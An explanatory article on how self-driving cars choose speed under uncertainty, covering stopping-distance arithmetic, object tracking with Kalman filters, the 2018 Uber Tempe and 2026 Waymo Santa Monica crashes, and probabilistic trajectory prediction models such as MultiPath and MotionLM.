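# Predicting other road users and slowing down under uncertainty in self-driving cars

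## How a self-driving car decides how fast to go

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. The best-known fleet belongs to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that its driverless taxis reached 14 cities in September 2026. Waymo says its cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems only in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

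The software constantly chooses the car's path and speed. On an ordinary street, the lane mostly determines the path, so the software has more freedom over speed. Speed also largely determines what happens when the software is wrong about another road user, meaning any person, animal or vehicle that can move and that the car must account for.

### From sensors to brakes

Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 13 m/s (about 29 mph), and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb about 40 m ahead. She may wait for the car to pass or step into the road.

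*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical sequence of steps from that scene to the brakes. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) collect raw data, which the software matches to a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. Perception then detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. For each road user, the software keeps a track, which is a running estimate updated with every new sensor reading. In this scene, the track describes a pedestrian standing still 40 m ahead, half a metre from the lane. Prediction forecasts what she will do over the next several seconds, usually as a few possible futures, each with a probability. Given those futures, the planner looks for a path and speed for the next few seconds that are safe and reasonably comfortable. Control converts the chosen path and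 speed into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure.

The car repeats this chain with fresh data several times a second. At ten cycles a second, it moves 1.3 m between plans, so it carries out only the first small part of each plan before a newer one replaces it. The planner therefore does not have to decide yet whether the pedestrian will cross, as long as it picks a speed that leaves room to respond if she starts crossing half a second later.

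An error at one stage also affects the stages after it. If the perception system fails to detect a person, the prediction system can't forecast her movement and the planner won't slow the car for her.

In a modular design, engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate programs that pass each other explicit results, such as a list of tracks. In an end-to-end design, they train one neural network as a whole to turn sensor data into driving commands.

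The line between end-to-end systems and others is blurry in practice, which is why the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems. Waymo's system is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model trained jointly from sensors to trajectory. The model also outputs explicit objects and road features, so a separate onboard layer can check each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network is too opaque to trust at scale. Axios noted that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since strict requirements for safety evidence favour the company with the most miles.

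A modular car estimates the probability that a pedestrian will step out, and an engineer can read that estimate, compare it with what pedestrians actually do, and set a limit on it. A pure end-to-end network may well slow down near a kerb because the human drivers in its training data did, without estimating that probability.

### Who acts when the software cannot continue

The standard levels of driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver supervises the whole time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam assistant on a freeway, whose driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) works the same way on city streets. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that its driver must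 be able to step in instantly if the system hesitates or behaves oddly. The car is not required to warn the driver first.

Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), software at Level 3 and above performs the complete driving task while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person in the driver's seat still has to respond when the car signals for help. At Level 4, which Waymo claims for its taxis, nobody in the car has to do anything. The software must handle its own failures and bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, but it only has to drive within set areas or conditions. Level 5 software has to drive without those limits on area and conditions.

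People may still help a driverless car remotely. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, gives SAE's definition of remote assistance as information or advice from a human elsewhere to a vehicle in driverless operation. Because advice takes time to arrive, the car has to act without it in the roughly two seconds that determine what happens at the kerb.

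### How far a car needs to stop

A stop has two parts. During the reaction time *t*, before the brakes bite, the car keeps its speed *v* and covers a distance *vt*. Once it is braking at a constant rate *a*, it needs *v/a* seconds to stop, and its average speed over those seconds is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/2*a*. Together:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

We assume the car on the city street takes half a second to react, which covers detecting the movement, replanning and building up brake pressure. Braking at 4 m/s² is firm enough for passengers to notice. Braking at 8 m/s² is an emergency stop, close to the limit of what tyres can do on a dry road.

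| Speed | Braking rate | Reaction distance | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s (29 mph) | 4 m/s² | 6.5 m | 21.1 m | 27.6 m |
| 13 m/s (29 mph) | 8 m/s² | 6.5 m | 10.6 m | 17.1 m |
| 8 m/s (18 mph) | 4 m/s² | 4.0 m | 8.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 8 m/s (18 mph) | 8 m/s² | 4.0 m | 4.0 m | 8.0 m |

The formula agrees with the figures that British learner drivers memorise. Driving Theory 4 All's *Learning to drive* reproduces the official table, which gives 9 m of thinking and 14 m of braking at 30 mph. These distances imply a reaction time of about 0.67 s and a braking rate of about 6.5 m/s², values that also fit the rest of the table reasonably well. People usually take longer to react. A literature review by the transport research organisation TRL for Brake, a road-safety charity, put the average at 1.5 s, which adds 11 m at 30 mph. An automated car that reacts in half a second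 therefore has a real advantage over the average driver.

Speed matters more than reaction time because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Driving at 8 m/s instead of 13 m/s, a 38% reduction, shortens the stopping distance by 57%. Even with no reaction delay, a car braking at 4 m/s² from 13 m/s needs 21 m to stop, while a car braking equally hard from 8 m/s needs only 12 m, including a half-second delay.

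### What slowing down buys, and what it costs

Suppose the software predicts that a pedestrian will very likely wait, but she steps out when the car is 12 m away. At 13 m/s, the car travels 6.5 m before it starts to brake. Even emergency braking over the remaining 5.5 m only slows it to 9 m/s, so it hits her at about 20 mph. At 8 m/s, with the same wrong forecast, firm braking stops the car just as it reaches her.

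Slowing down therefore protects against a wrong prediction with little delay. Better forecasts take data and training and will still sometimes be wrong about an individual, but a lower speed helps whichever way the person moves. If the car starts braking gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it sees her 40 m away, it slows from 13 m/s to 8 m/s with about 14 m to go. It can then pass her at 8 m/s and speed up again at the same rate. The whole manoeuvre takes about 1.6 seconds longer than holding 13 m/s.

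Slowing down does not remove the danger, because there is always a last stretch in which the car can no longer stop for her. At the firm braking rate, the lower speed shortens that stretch from 27.6 m to 12 m. But the car also takes longer to cover each metre, so the time it spends in the stretch falls only from about 2.1 s to 1.5 s. Much of the benefit comes from the lower speed of any impact.

Even with fast reactions, a self-driving car that keeps its speed and relies on hard braking risks being hit from behind. Emergency braking from 13 m/s takes 17 m in the table, not much more than firm braking from 8 m/s, but the car behind also has to stop. A human driver following one second behind, or 13 m at this speed, needs 32.5 m to stop, given TRL's reaction time of 1.5 s and the official table's braking rate of about 6.5 m/s². If the automated car brakes at 4 m/s², it travels another 21 m,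 and the follower stops with a metre or two to spare. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it travels less than 11 m, and the follower hits it at nearly 11 m/s, or 24 mph. Hard braking also throws passengers about and needs grip that a wet road may not provide. Waymo's automated "Critic", which reviews its cars' driving, assesses comfort under braking, among other things.

A real crash in January 2026 was much like the kerb example. Just after 8:30 in the morning, outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue of stopped traffic and ran across the street, passing between the front of that car and a large SUV. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit was 25 mph, and a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to the NTSB. The car braked and hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to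 transparency and road safety* (2026) reported an impact speed below 6 mph and estimated, using the company's model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, thought this was the wrong comparison. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he argued that a careful human driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off beforehand or taken another street, and so would never have needed the panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

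Waymo's own numbers give him some support. For a given braking force, braking over a given distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started at √253 = 15.9 mph, saw the child at the same distance and braked just as hard would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation leaves out the child's own movement, and a slower car would have reached her a moment later in her run. Still, by this estimate, driving roughly 1 mph slower would have avoided the collision, and the car would have been below 15.9 mph if it had kept to the limit of the zone it had just left. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation, partly into whether the car showed appropriate caution for the place.

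### The rule: when unsure, slow down

The idea behind Koopman's complaint is old. *The Official Highway Code*, Britain's rule book for road users, tells drivers to go slowly enough to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. The rule requires no probabilities, but it does not settle what to do about a visible pedestrian who has not moved yet, because the road in front of the car is clear.

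When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb, an automated car can compute a measure of uncertainty or risk for the next few seconds, such as the probability that she steps out. The car keeps its speed while the measure is below a threshold, slows down when it passes the threshold, and stops if it climbs far enough. The threshold is needed because delays add up. Losing 1.6 seconds to one pedestrian matters little, but on a shopping street with someone at the kerb every 30 m, a car that slows for all of them never gets back up to speed. Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, note that one family of planners that weigh risk depends on accurate prediction and can become overly conservative when the situation is uncertain.

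So the rule is easy to state and sounds like common sense. It rests on two assumptions, and either can fail.

The first is that the car measures its uncertainty correctly. Suppose the software has classified the pedestrian as a signpost with 99% confidence. Signposts don't move, so the software is also confident in its forecast. The measured uncertainty stays low, and the rule lets the car pass her at 13 m/s. The measure can also miss a person the car hasn't detected, as in Santa Monica. The car had no track of the child until she came out from behind the SUV, so it had no forecast about her to be unsure of. Before then, any reason for caution had to come from the surroundings, such as a school, the time of day, or a line of stopped cars with children getting out.

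The second assumption is that slowing down is safer than going on. This is nearly always true at the kerb with an empty road behind. With a driver one second behind, it depends on how hard the car brakes, and therefore on how early the software detected the uncertainty. In some places a slow or stationary car is itself a hazard, so a car whose software becomes uncertain halfway over a railway crossing should keep moving.

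## Tracking: what the car believes is there now

Before the software can estimate the chance that a pedestrian will step off the kerb, it needs to establish that she is there, where she is and how she is moving. From each sensor frame, the perception software produces detections, which are boxes around objects, each with a position, a size, a likely type and a confidence score. Because a detection covers only one frame, the software links the detections of one road user over time into a track. Ideally, the track includes a measure of how far off her estimated position, speed, heading and type may be. Prediction starts from the track's estimate of her current state.

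The car needs tracks to estimate speed, for example. Suppose the detected position of a standing pedestrian is typically off by 0.25 m. Two detections of her will then typically be about 0.35 m apart, and if the frames are a tenth of a second apart, she appears to be running at 3.5 m/s. The software has to combine many detections before it can tell that she is standing still.

### One cycle

Many trackers repeat the same steps for every new frame, a design that *OptiPMB* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls tracking-by-detection. The tracker moves each track forward to the time of the new frame, using the track's estimated speed. It then matches the new detections to the tracks, a step called data association, and uses each matched detection to correct its track. It starts a new track for each unmatched detection and deletes any track that has gone too long without a detection.

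Matching gets difficult when people are close together. Suppose the tracker predicts one pedestrian 5.0 m along the pavement and another at 6.0 m, and the new frame has detections at 5.8 m and 6.9 m. If the tracker matches the closest pair first, it gives the detection at 5.8 m to the second pedestrian and leaves the first with the detection at 6.9 m, which is 1.9 m away. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. Here that keeps the two people in order, with a total of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 m instead of 2.1 m. Trackers usually add a gate, a distance beyond which they reject a match.

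This approach is still in use. *Foundation4D* (2026) uses a tracker that combines Hungarian matching, a distance gate and a time limit for unmatched tracks. It works on recorded clips, so it can also use later detections to correct earlier positions, which a car on the road cannot do.

Other methods consider several possible pairings of detections and tracks instead of choosing one immediately. Joint probabilistic data association corrects a track with a weighted average of the nearby detections. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible pairings and uses later frames to choose between them.

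### The Kalman filter

The usual tool for moving a track forward and correcting it is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft. It stores a best estimate and a variance, the square of the typical error. In one dimension, for a pedestrian walking along the pavement at a known speed *v*, the prediction step is:

*x*⁻ = *x* + *v*Δ*t*  and  *P*⁻ = *P* + *Q*

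Here *x* is her estimated position, *P* is its variance and Δ*t* is the time between frames. *Q*, the process noise, allows for changes of pace that the constant-speed assumption leaves out. When a detection *z* arrives with variance *R*, the filter corrects the estimate:

*K* = *P*⁻ / (*P*⁻ + *R*),  *x* = *x*⁻ + *K*(*z* − *x*⁻),  *P* = (1 − *K*)*P*⁻

The gain *K* is the weight on the new detection. It is close to 1 when the track is much less certain than the detection and close to 0 when the track is much more certain. Real trackers use the same equations with matrices, so that one filter handles position and speed together. For example, the equation for *P*⁻ becomes *P*⁻ = *FPF*ᵀ + *Q*, where *F* describes how the state changes in one step.

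In this example, the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and a frame arrives every 0.1 seconds. Her estimated position is 5.00 m with a variance of 0.02 m², which is a typical error of 14 cm. We set *Q* to 0.01 m² and *R* to 0.06 m². After one ordinary frame, a parked van hides her for nine frames, and then she reappears.

| Frame | Predicted position | Variance before detection | Detection | Weight *K* | Corrected position | Variance after |
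|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, seen | 5.14 m | 0.03 m² | 5.29 m | 1/3 | 5.19 m | 0.02 m² |
| 10, hidden | 6.45 m | 0.11 m² | none | none | 6.45 m | 0.11 m² |
| 11, seen again | 6.59 m | 0.12 m² | 6.29 m | 2/3 | 6.39 m | 0.04 m² |

While she is visible, each detection cancels the growth in variance. While she is behind the van, no detection corrects the prediction, and the variance rises more than fivefold in under a second. *Efficient Online 3D Multi-Camera Multi-Object Tracking and Pose Estimation* (2026) likewise sets the updated mean and covariance equal to the predicted ones when its filter has no detection. When she reappears 30 cm behind her predicted position, the car's filter gives the detection twice its usual weight.

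The example understates the growth because it assumes her speed is known. If her speed is uncertain by 0.5 m/s, that adds 0.25 m² to the variance of her position after one second behind the van and 1 m² after two, since the error in position grows in proportion to time and the variance in proportion to time squared.

The detection *z* does not appear in either equation for the variance. If the pedestrian had reappeared a metre from her predicted position, the filter would still have given a variance of 0.04 m². The variance therefore follows from the chosen values of *Q* and *R*, and if those are poor, the filter can give a small variance for an estimate that is far off. *Learning Vehicle Trajectory Uncertainty* (2022) covers ways of choosing *Q*, and notes that setting it to zero may leave the filter unstable or less than optimal. In our example, with *Q* at zero, the weight on a new detection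 would fall to about 1% after ten seconds of detections. If the pedestrian then stopped, her estimated position would keep moving forward.

According to *UncertaintyTrack* (2024), leading trackers computed the detection noise from preset coefficients that did not adapt to the detection. The paper proposed instead using the detector's estimate of its error for each box, so that the tracker would give less weight to a blurred or distant figure.

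### Whether anything is there, and what it is

Detectors miss real people and sometimes report people who don't exist. Simple trackers handle this by counting, for example by deleting a track after a set number of misses. Ding and colleagues use a filter that gives each possible object a probability *r* of existing and, if it exists, a distribution over its position and motion.

Suppose *r* is 95% and the detector finds a visible pedestrian 90% of the time. If it finds nothing in the next frame, Bayes' rule gives:

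*r* = 0.95 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 66%

A second miss reduces *r* to 16%. These numbers make sense if she is on an open pavement. Behind the van, though, the detector would hardly ever find her, so a miss is weak evidence that she has gone. With a detection probability of 10%, two misses only reduce *r* from 95% to 94%. Ding and colleagues therefore adapt the detection probability so that the tracker doesn't drop hidden objects.

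A track can also hold probabilities for its type, such as 70% pedestrian, 20% cyclist and 10% something else. The type matters because software expects different movements from a pedestrian, a cyclist and a signpost. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares two nearly identical predictors feeding the same planner, only one of which receives these probabilities.

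### Several ways of moving

No single motion model suits a person who may stand still one moment and walk the next. Ding and colleagues' filter uses a model for objects that turn and accelerate. Another approach runs several models at once and shifts probability towards whichever best predicted the latest detection.

Suppose the car gives a 90% chance that the pedestrian at the kerb is standing and a 10% chance that she has begun to walk at 1.4 m/s. Half a second later, it detects her 0.7 m from where she stood, which is where she would be if she were walking. With a combined variance of 0.09 m² for prediction and detection, that detection is about 15 times more likely if she is walking than if she is standing, because exp(0.7² / (2 × 0.09)) ≈ 15. The odds that she is walking rise from 1:9 to about 15:9, a probability of 63%. A tenth of a second after she set off, she would have moved only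 14 cm, and the detection would barely have changed the odds.

With a 63% chance that she is walking, averaging the models gives a speed of about 0.9 m/s, which fits neither a standing person nor one walking normally. Keeping only the more likely model ignores the 37% chance that she is still standing. *ModTrack* (2026) considers several motion modes for each tracked person but keeps only the dominant one for the next frame.

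### The 2018 crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with a safety operator in the driver's seat. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

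| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
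| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, about 350 feet away. However, whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her tracking history and treated her as a new object. A new object had no measured speed, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. When a classification lasted for a second reading, the software had some history again, but it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. In both cases, it failed to predict that she would walk across the road.

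Losing her position history was a tracking failure. The lidar was still detecting her, and her earlier positions would have shown steady sideways movement regardless of how the software classified her. The software made the problem worse by treating her missing speed as zero. A Kalman filter would normally start a new track with a large variance on its speed. If the speed estimate had been 0 ± 1.5 m/s at 2.6 seconds before impact, the uncertainty in her position at the time of the crash would have been nearly 4 m, more than the width of a typical lane. That would have been a reason to slow down even if the software couldn't identify her.

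The assumption about lanes was a prediction failure. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block, although it might have extrapolated such a path for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one. The NTSB considered mid-block crossing a risk Uber should have anticipated, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators reported meeting people who crossed mid-block.

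The software had detected an emergency by 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking rate faster than 5 m/s³, and it responded by holding back its braking for one second. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the crash after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

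The tracking and prediction errors used up the time in which the car could have stopped. From braking tests at the site, the NTSB worked out that the car would have stopped short of her if full braking had begun about two seconds before impact. The rule for acting then kept the car from hitting her at a lower speed. The car was about 22 m away when it recognised the emergency. We roughly calculate that braking at once, within the software's limits, would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. With the looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. On these figures, the slow build-up of braking raised the impact speed more than the one-second delay did.

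Other safeguards could have helped. Uber turned off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations. The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, allow for mid-block crossings and drop the delay. Uber reported that in a simulation using the crash data, a September 2018 version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version included other changes, so the simulation can't show how much the tracking fix achieved by itself.

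### Learned trackers and models without tracks

Neural networks now do parts of the cycle. Some trackers use a network to compare the appearance of detections and leave the position estimate to a Kalman filter. *CDKF-Track* (2026) and related work learn the filter itself from data and rely less on preset assumptions about motion and noise. Other networks represent each object by a learned set of numbers, called a query, and match objects implicitly by carrying the queries from frame to frame. Engineers can train such a tracker together with the rest of an end-to-end system, but a query is much harder to inspect than a position with a variance.

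Hand-built filters remain competitive. Ding and colleagues' tracker scored 0.767 out of a possible 1 on the main tracking measure of nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They describe this as state-of-the-art. The tracker's input still comes from a trained detector.

Some recent systems forecast directly from detections, without explicit tracks. *ForeSight* (2025) reports an average forecast error 1.78 m lower than that of a similar model that used tracks. That model was trained on perfect, human-checked histories, so the result is stronger evidence that such training copes badly with a real tracker's mistakes than that tracks themselves have little value. *MASAR* (2026), which also works without a tracker, argues that the queries in end-to-end systems mainly help to recognise the same object again and do not fully replace an accurate past path.

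Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAP*, measured how much broken tracks worsen forecasts. They removed the labels that link each road user's detections over time from the input to QCNet, a strong forecasting model. The miss rate, the share of cases in which even the best of six forecasts ended more than 2 m from the true position, rose from 16% to 52%. QCNet had not been trained for this, and the rate fell to 21% after its final stage was retrained on broken tracks. The group's own model, which reconstructs a likely history from unlabelled past detections, had a miss rate of 17%.

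The researchers also let QCNet's history build up again from nothing. QCNet took 1.3 to 1.4 seconds to overtake their model, and in that time vehicles in the data travelled 10.7 m on average. In Tempe, the software discarded the woman's tracking history several times in just over a second.

### What a single best estimate leaves out

A tracker may compute a variance, an existence probability and a spread of types for each object, but pass only a list of points to the next program. *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) pointed out that many trackers already produce the variances, and proposed passing them to the forecasting model. Without them, a pedestrian who has just emerged from behind the van appears as precisely located as one in plain view. Discarding objects with low existence probabilities also hides uncertainty. If the cutoff is 50%, for example, the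 planner receives no information about a person who has a 40% chance of being there.

Uncertain matching is easy to lose in this way. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, add it to the error of the detections themselves:

total variance = average variance of the candidate detections + variance between their positions

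If two equally plausible detections lie 2 m apart, each with a variance of 0.06 m², the total variance around their midpoint is 0.06 + 1.00 = 1.06 m², a typical error of about 1 m. A tracker that picks one detection and reports only that detection's error gives 24 cm.

The group tested three forecasting models on pedestrians. When models trained on clean paths received imperfect ones, the regions meant to contain the true position 95% of the time contained it between 26% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Smoothing the paths with a Kalman filter first made the forecasts more accurate, but for two of the three models on footage of an Oxford street, the regions also shrank, so they contained the true position less often.

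Training on realistic tracking errors, guided by a model that had seen the clean paths, raised the worst figure from 26% to 86%. The forecasts also became more accurate, but the regions grew almost tenfold in area. Every model in that comparison received the variances, so the gain came from the training. In a separate test, supplying the variances improved all three models' forecasts.

The main tests used surveillance footage, not sensors on a moving car. The method also doesn't handle missing detections or tracks that have already switched from one person to another, so it would not by itself have recovered the history that Uber's software discarded.

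## Predicted motion as a set of probabilities

A track describes the pedestrian at the kerb as she is now. The car is 40 m away at 13 m/s and will reach her in about three seconds, so the planner needs an estimate of where she may be by then. The prediction software forecasts her movement over a set time, usually 3 to 8 seconds, called the prediction horizon.

### Why one path is not enough

Suppose a car is waiting at the foot of a T-junction without indicating, and half of drivers there turn left and half turn right. Two seconds after setting off, it will be about 5 m to the left or right of where it started. Engineers could train a model to predict a single path by minimising the average squared error. Predicting "left" gives an error of zero half the time and 10 m the other half, so the average squared error is 50 m². Predicting straight ahead gives an error of 5 m every time, so the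 average is 25 m². The model therefore learns to predict straight ahead, which no driver takes because it leads off the road.

The planner needs both turns, each with a probability. Forecasters call each distinct thing a road user might do a mode.

### A mixture of paths

Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, gave Waymo's version of this idea. Their network starts from a fixed set of typical paths, assigns each one a probability, shifts it to fit the scene and attaches an uncertainty to every point on it. The successor, *MultiPath++* (2021), writes the forecast as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

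*p*(*s*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ Πₜ *N*(*s*ₜ; *μ*ᵢₜ, *Σ*ᵢₜ)

Here *s* is a whole future path, *s*ₜ is its position at time *t*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability of mode *i*. At each time step, each mode has a mean position *μ*ᵢₜ and a covariance *Σ*ᵢₜ, the two-dimensional version of the variance in a Kalman filter. The covariance usually grows with time, as the variance does for the pedestrian hidden behind the van.

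We can use three modes for the pedestrian at the kerb and track only how far she has moved towards the other side of the road. The figures after ± are typical errors.

| Mode | Probability | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 80% | 0 ± 0.1 m | 0 ± 0.2 m | 0 ± 0.3 m |
| Walks across | 15% | 1.4 ± 0.3 m | 2.8 ± 0.6 m | 4.2 ± 0.9 m |
| Runs across | 5% | 3.0 ± 0.6 m | 6.0 ± 1.2 m | 9.0 ± 1.8 m |

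The car's lane begins half a metre from her feet, and we assume it is 3.5 m wide. When the car arrives after three seconds, the probability that she is in the lane is 5% if she is in the waiting mode, 41% if she walks and under 1% if she runs, because a runner has usually crossed the lane by then. Weighting these by the probability of each mode gives about 10% overall.

Nearly two fifths of that 10% comes from the waiting mode. A bell curve with a typical error of 0.3 m puts 5% of its probability more than half a metre towards the road, whether or not waiting people drift that far. So the result depends on the shape engineers choose for the uncertainty as well as on the probability of each mode.

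Engineers train such a model on recorded traffic, using the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to what really happened:

loss = −log *p*(*s*)

Suppose she walks and is 4.5 m across after three seconds. The forecast in the table has a density of 0.063 per metre at that position, so its loss for that moment alone is 2.8. A second forecast, with 40% on walking and 55% on waiting, would have a loss of 1.8. But when she waits, the second forecast's loss is higher than the first's by 0.37. If people wait 80% of the time and walk 15% of the time, the second forecast's loss is higher by about 0.15 on average. The average loss over many scenes is lowest when the probabilities match how often each outcome happens.

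### How training spoils the probabilities

That argument assumes that training can minimise this loss directly. In practice, each recorded scene contains only one future, and the modes tend to become nearly identical. Most developers therefore use a winner-take-all loss. For each scene, training picks the mode closest to the true path, moves it closer and raises its probability. The loss does not reward the other modes for being near the true path.

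*Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) showed that this procedure places the paths much as K-means does, a standard method that divides data into clusters and puts a centre in each. The paths cover the range of futures well, but they split one behaviour into many pieces. Models often produce 64 candidate paths and then keep five or six for the planner. Suppose 60% of cars at a junction turn right, and the model spreads this over twelve similar paths with 5% each. The other 40% go straight, over four paths with 10% each. The four most probable paths all go straight, so keeping only those four leaves out right turns, the most common behaviour.

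The group tested the effect on the public nuScenes driving dataset with a model called Wayformer. When they kept the five most probable of its 64 paths, the closest one ended 8.3 m from the true position on average. Merging neighbouring paths before choosing five cut this to 3.1 m, and a model trained to output only five paths reached 3.0 m. The researchers also kept the 64 paths fixed and retrained only their probabilities, so that each recorded future counted towards a group of neighbouring paths. This cut the error from 8.3 m to 5.7 m. The retraining is only a partial fix, because on Waymo's public dataset it cut the error by only 6%, and Wayformer's miss rate rose from 70% to 76%.

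*Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model so that it decodes modes one at a time, each conditioned on those before it. Training encourages the model to match the true future as early in the sequence as possible, which in turn encourages later modes to cover different futures. A faster version that decodes all modes in parallel won Waymo's 2025 contest for predicting pairs of interacting road users.

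### Prediction as language modelling

A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023), from Waymo, applies this method to traffic, using a vocabulary of movements called motion tokens.

The model works in half-second steps. It divides the distance a road user can move in one step, up to 18 m in either direction along each axis, into 128 intervals. Speeds change little in half a second, so each token encodes only the change from the previous step. This takes 13 options per axis, or 13² = 169 tokens in all, one of which means keeping the same speed and direction.

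To forecast eight seconds, the model:

1. encodes the map, the traffic lights and the recent tracks;
2. computes a probability for each of the 169 tokens, for every road user it is forecasting;
3. draws one token per road user at random, according to those probabilities;
4. adds the drawn tokens to the history and repeats from step 2, sixteen times in total.

Each run of the model produces one possible future, called a rollout. The model has no list of typical paths, or modes, so the software finds them by running the model many times, grouping similar rollouts and counting each group. If the pedestrian waits in 410 of 512 rollouts, her estimated probability of waiting is about 80%.

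Estimating a probability by counting rollouts takes many samples when the event is rare. If the model predicts a 1% chance that she runs out, there is an 85% chance that none of 16 rollouts will include it, and a less than 1% chance that none of 512 will. On the graphics processors that Seff and colleagues used, 128 rollouts for two road users took 76 milliseconds and 256 rollouts took 138. A car that replans ten times a second has 100 milliseconds for all the computing in each cycle.

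The way the model draws tokens can also remove rare events. Seff and colleagues use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. They found that it improved the samples while preserving diversity. But if the model gives a standing pedestrian a 96% chance of staying still in each half-second, the sampler drops every other token, and she never moves in any rollout. Without that cutoff, her chance of setting off within three seconds would be 1 − 0.96⁶, or 22%.

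### Marginal, joint and conditional forecasts

A marginal forecast predicts the motion of one road user on its own, a joint forecast predicts the motion of several together, and a conditional forecast predicts the motion of some given what another does. Scene prediction contests long favoured marginal forecasts because they are simpler. Newer competitions increasingly ask for joint forecasts, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

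Suppose car A is on a slip road and car B is in the lane that A needs to join, and they will reach the merge together. In 60% of such cases A goes first and B eases off, and in the other 40% B goes first and A drops back. The marginal forecast for A is then 60% "goes first" and 40% "gives way", and for B it is the reverse. Both are exactly right. A planner that treats them as independent multiplies them:

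| Outcome | True probability | Product of the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| A goes first, B gives way | 60% | 36% |
| B goes first, A gives way | 40% | 16% |
| Both go first | 0% | 24% |
| Both give way | 0% | 24% |

Almost half of the predicted probability is on outcomes that do not happen. A self-driving car following behind would brake for a crash that was predicted with 24% probability but was never going to happen.

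MotionLM avoids this because each road user's next token depends on everyone's earlier tokens. It still treats road users as independent within each half-second step, which is reasonable because drivers need about that long to react to each other. Seff and colleagues found that the predicted paths of two road users collided in 2.9% of scenes with this joint version, compared with 4.0% when the road users could not respond to each other.

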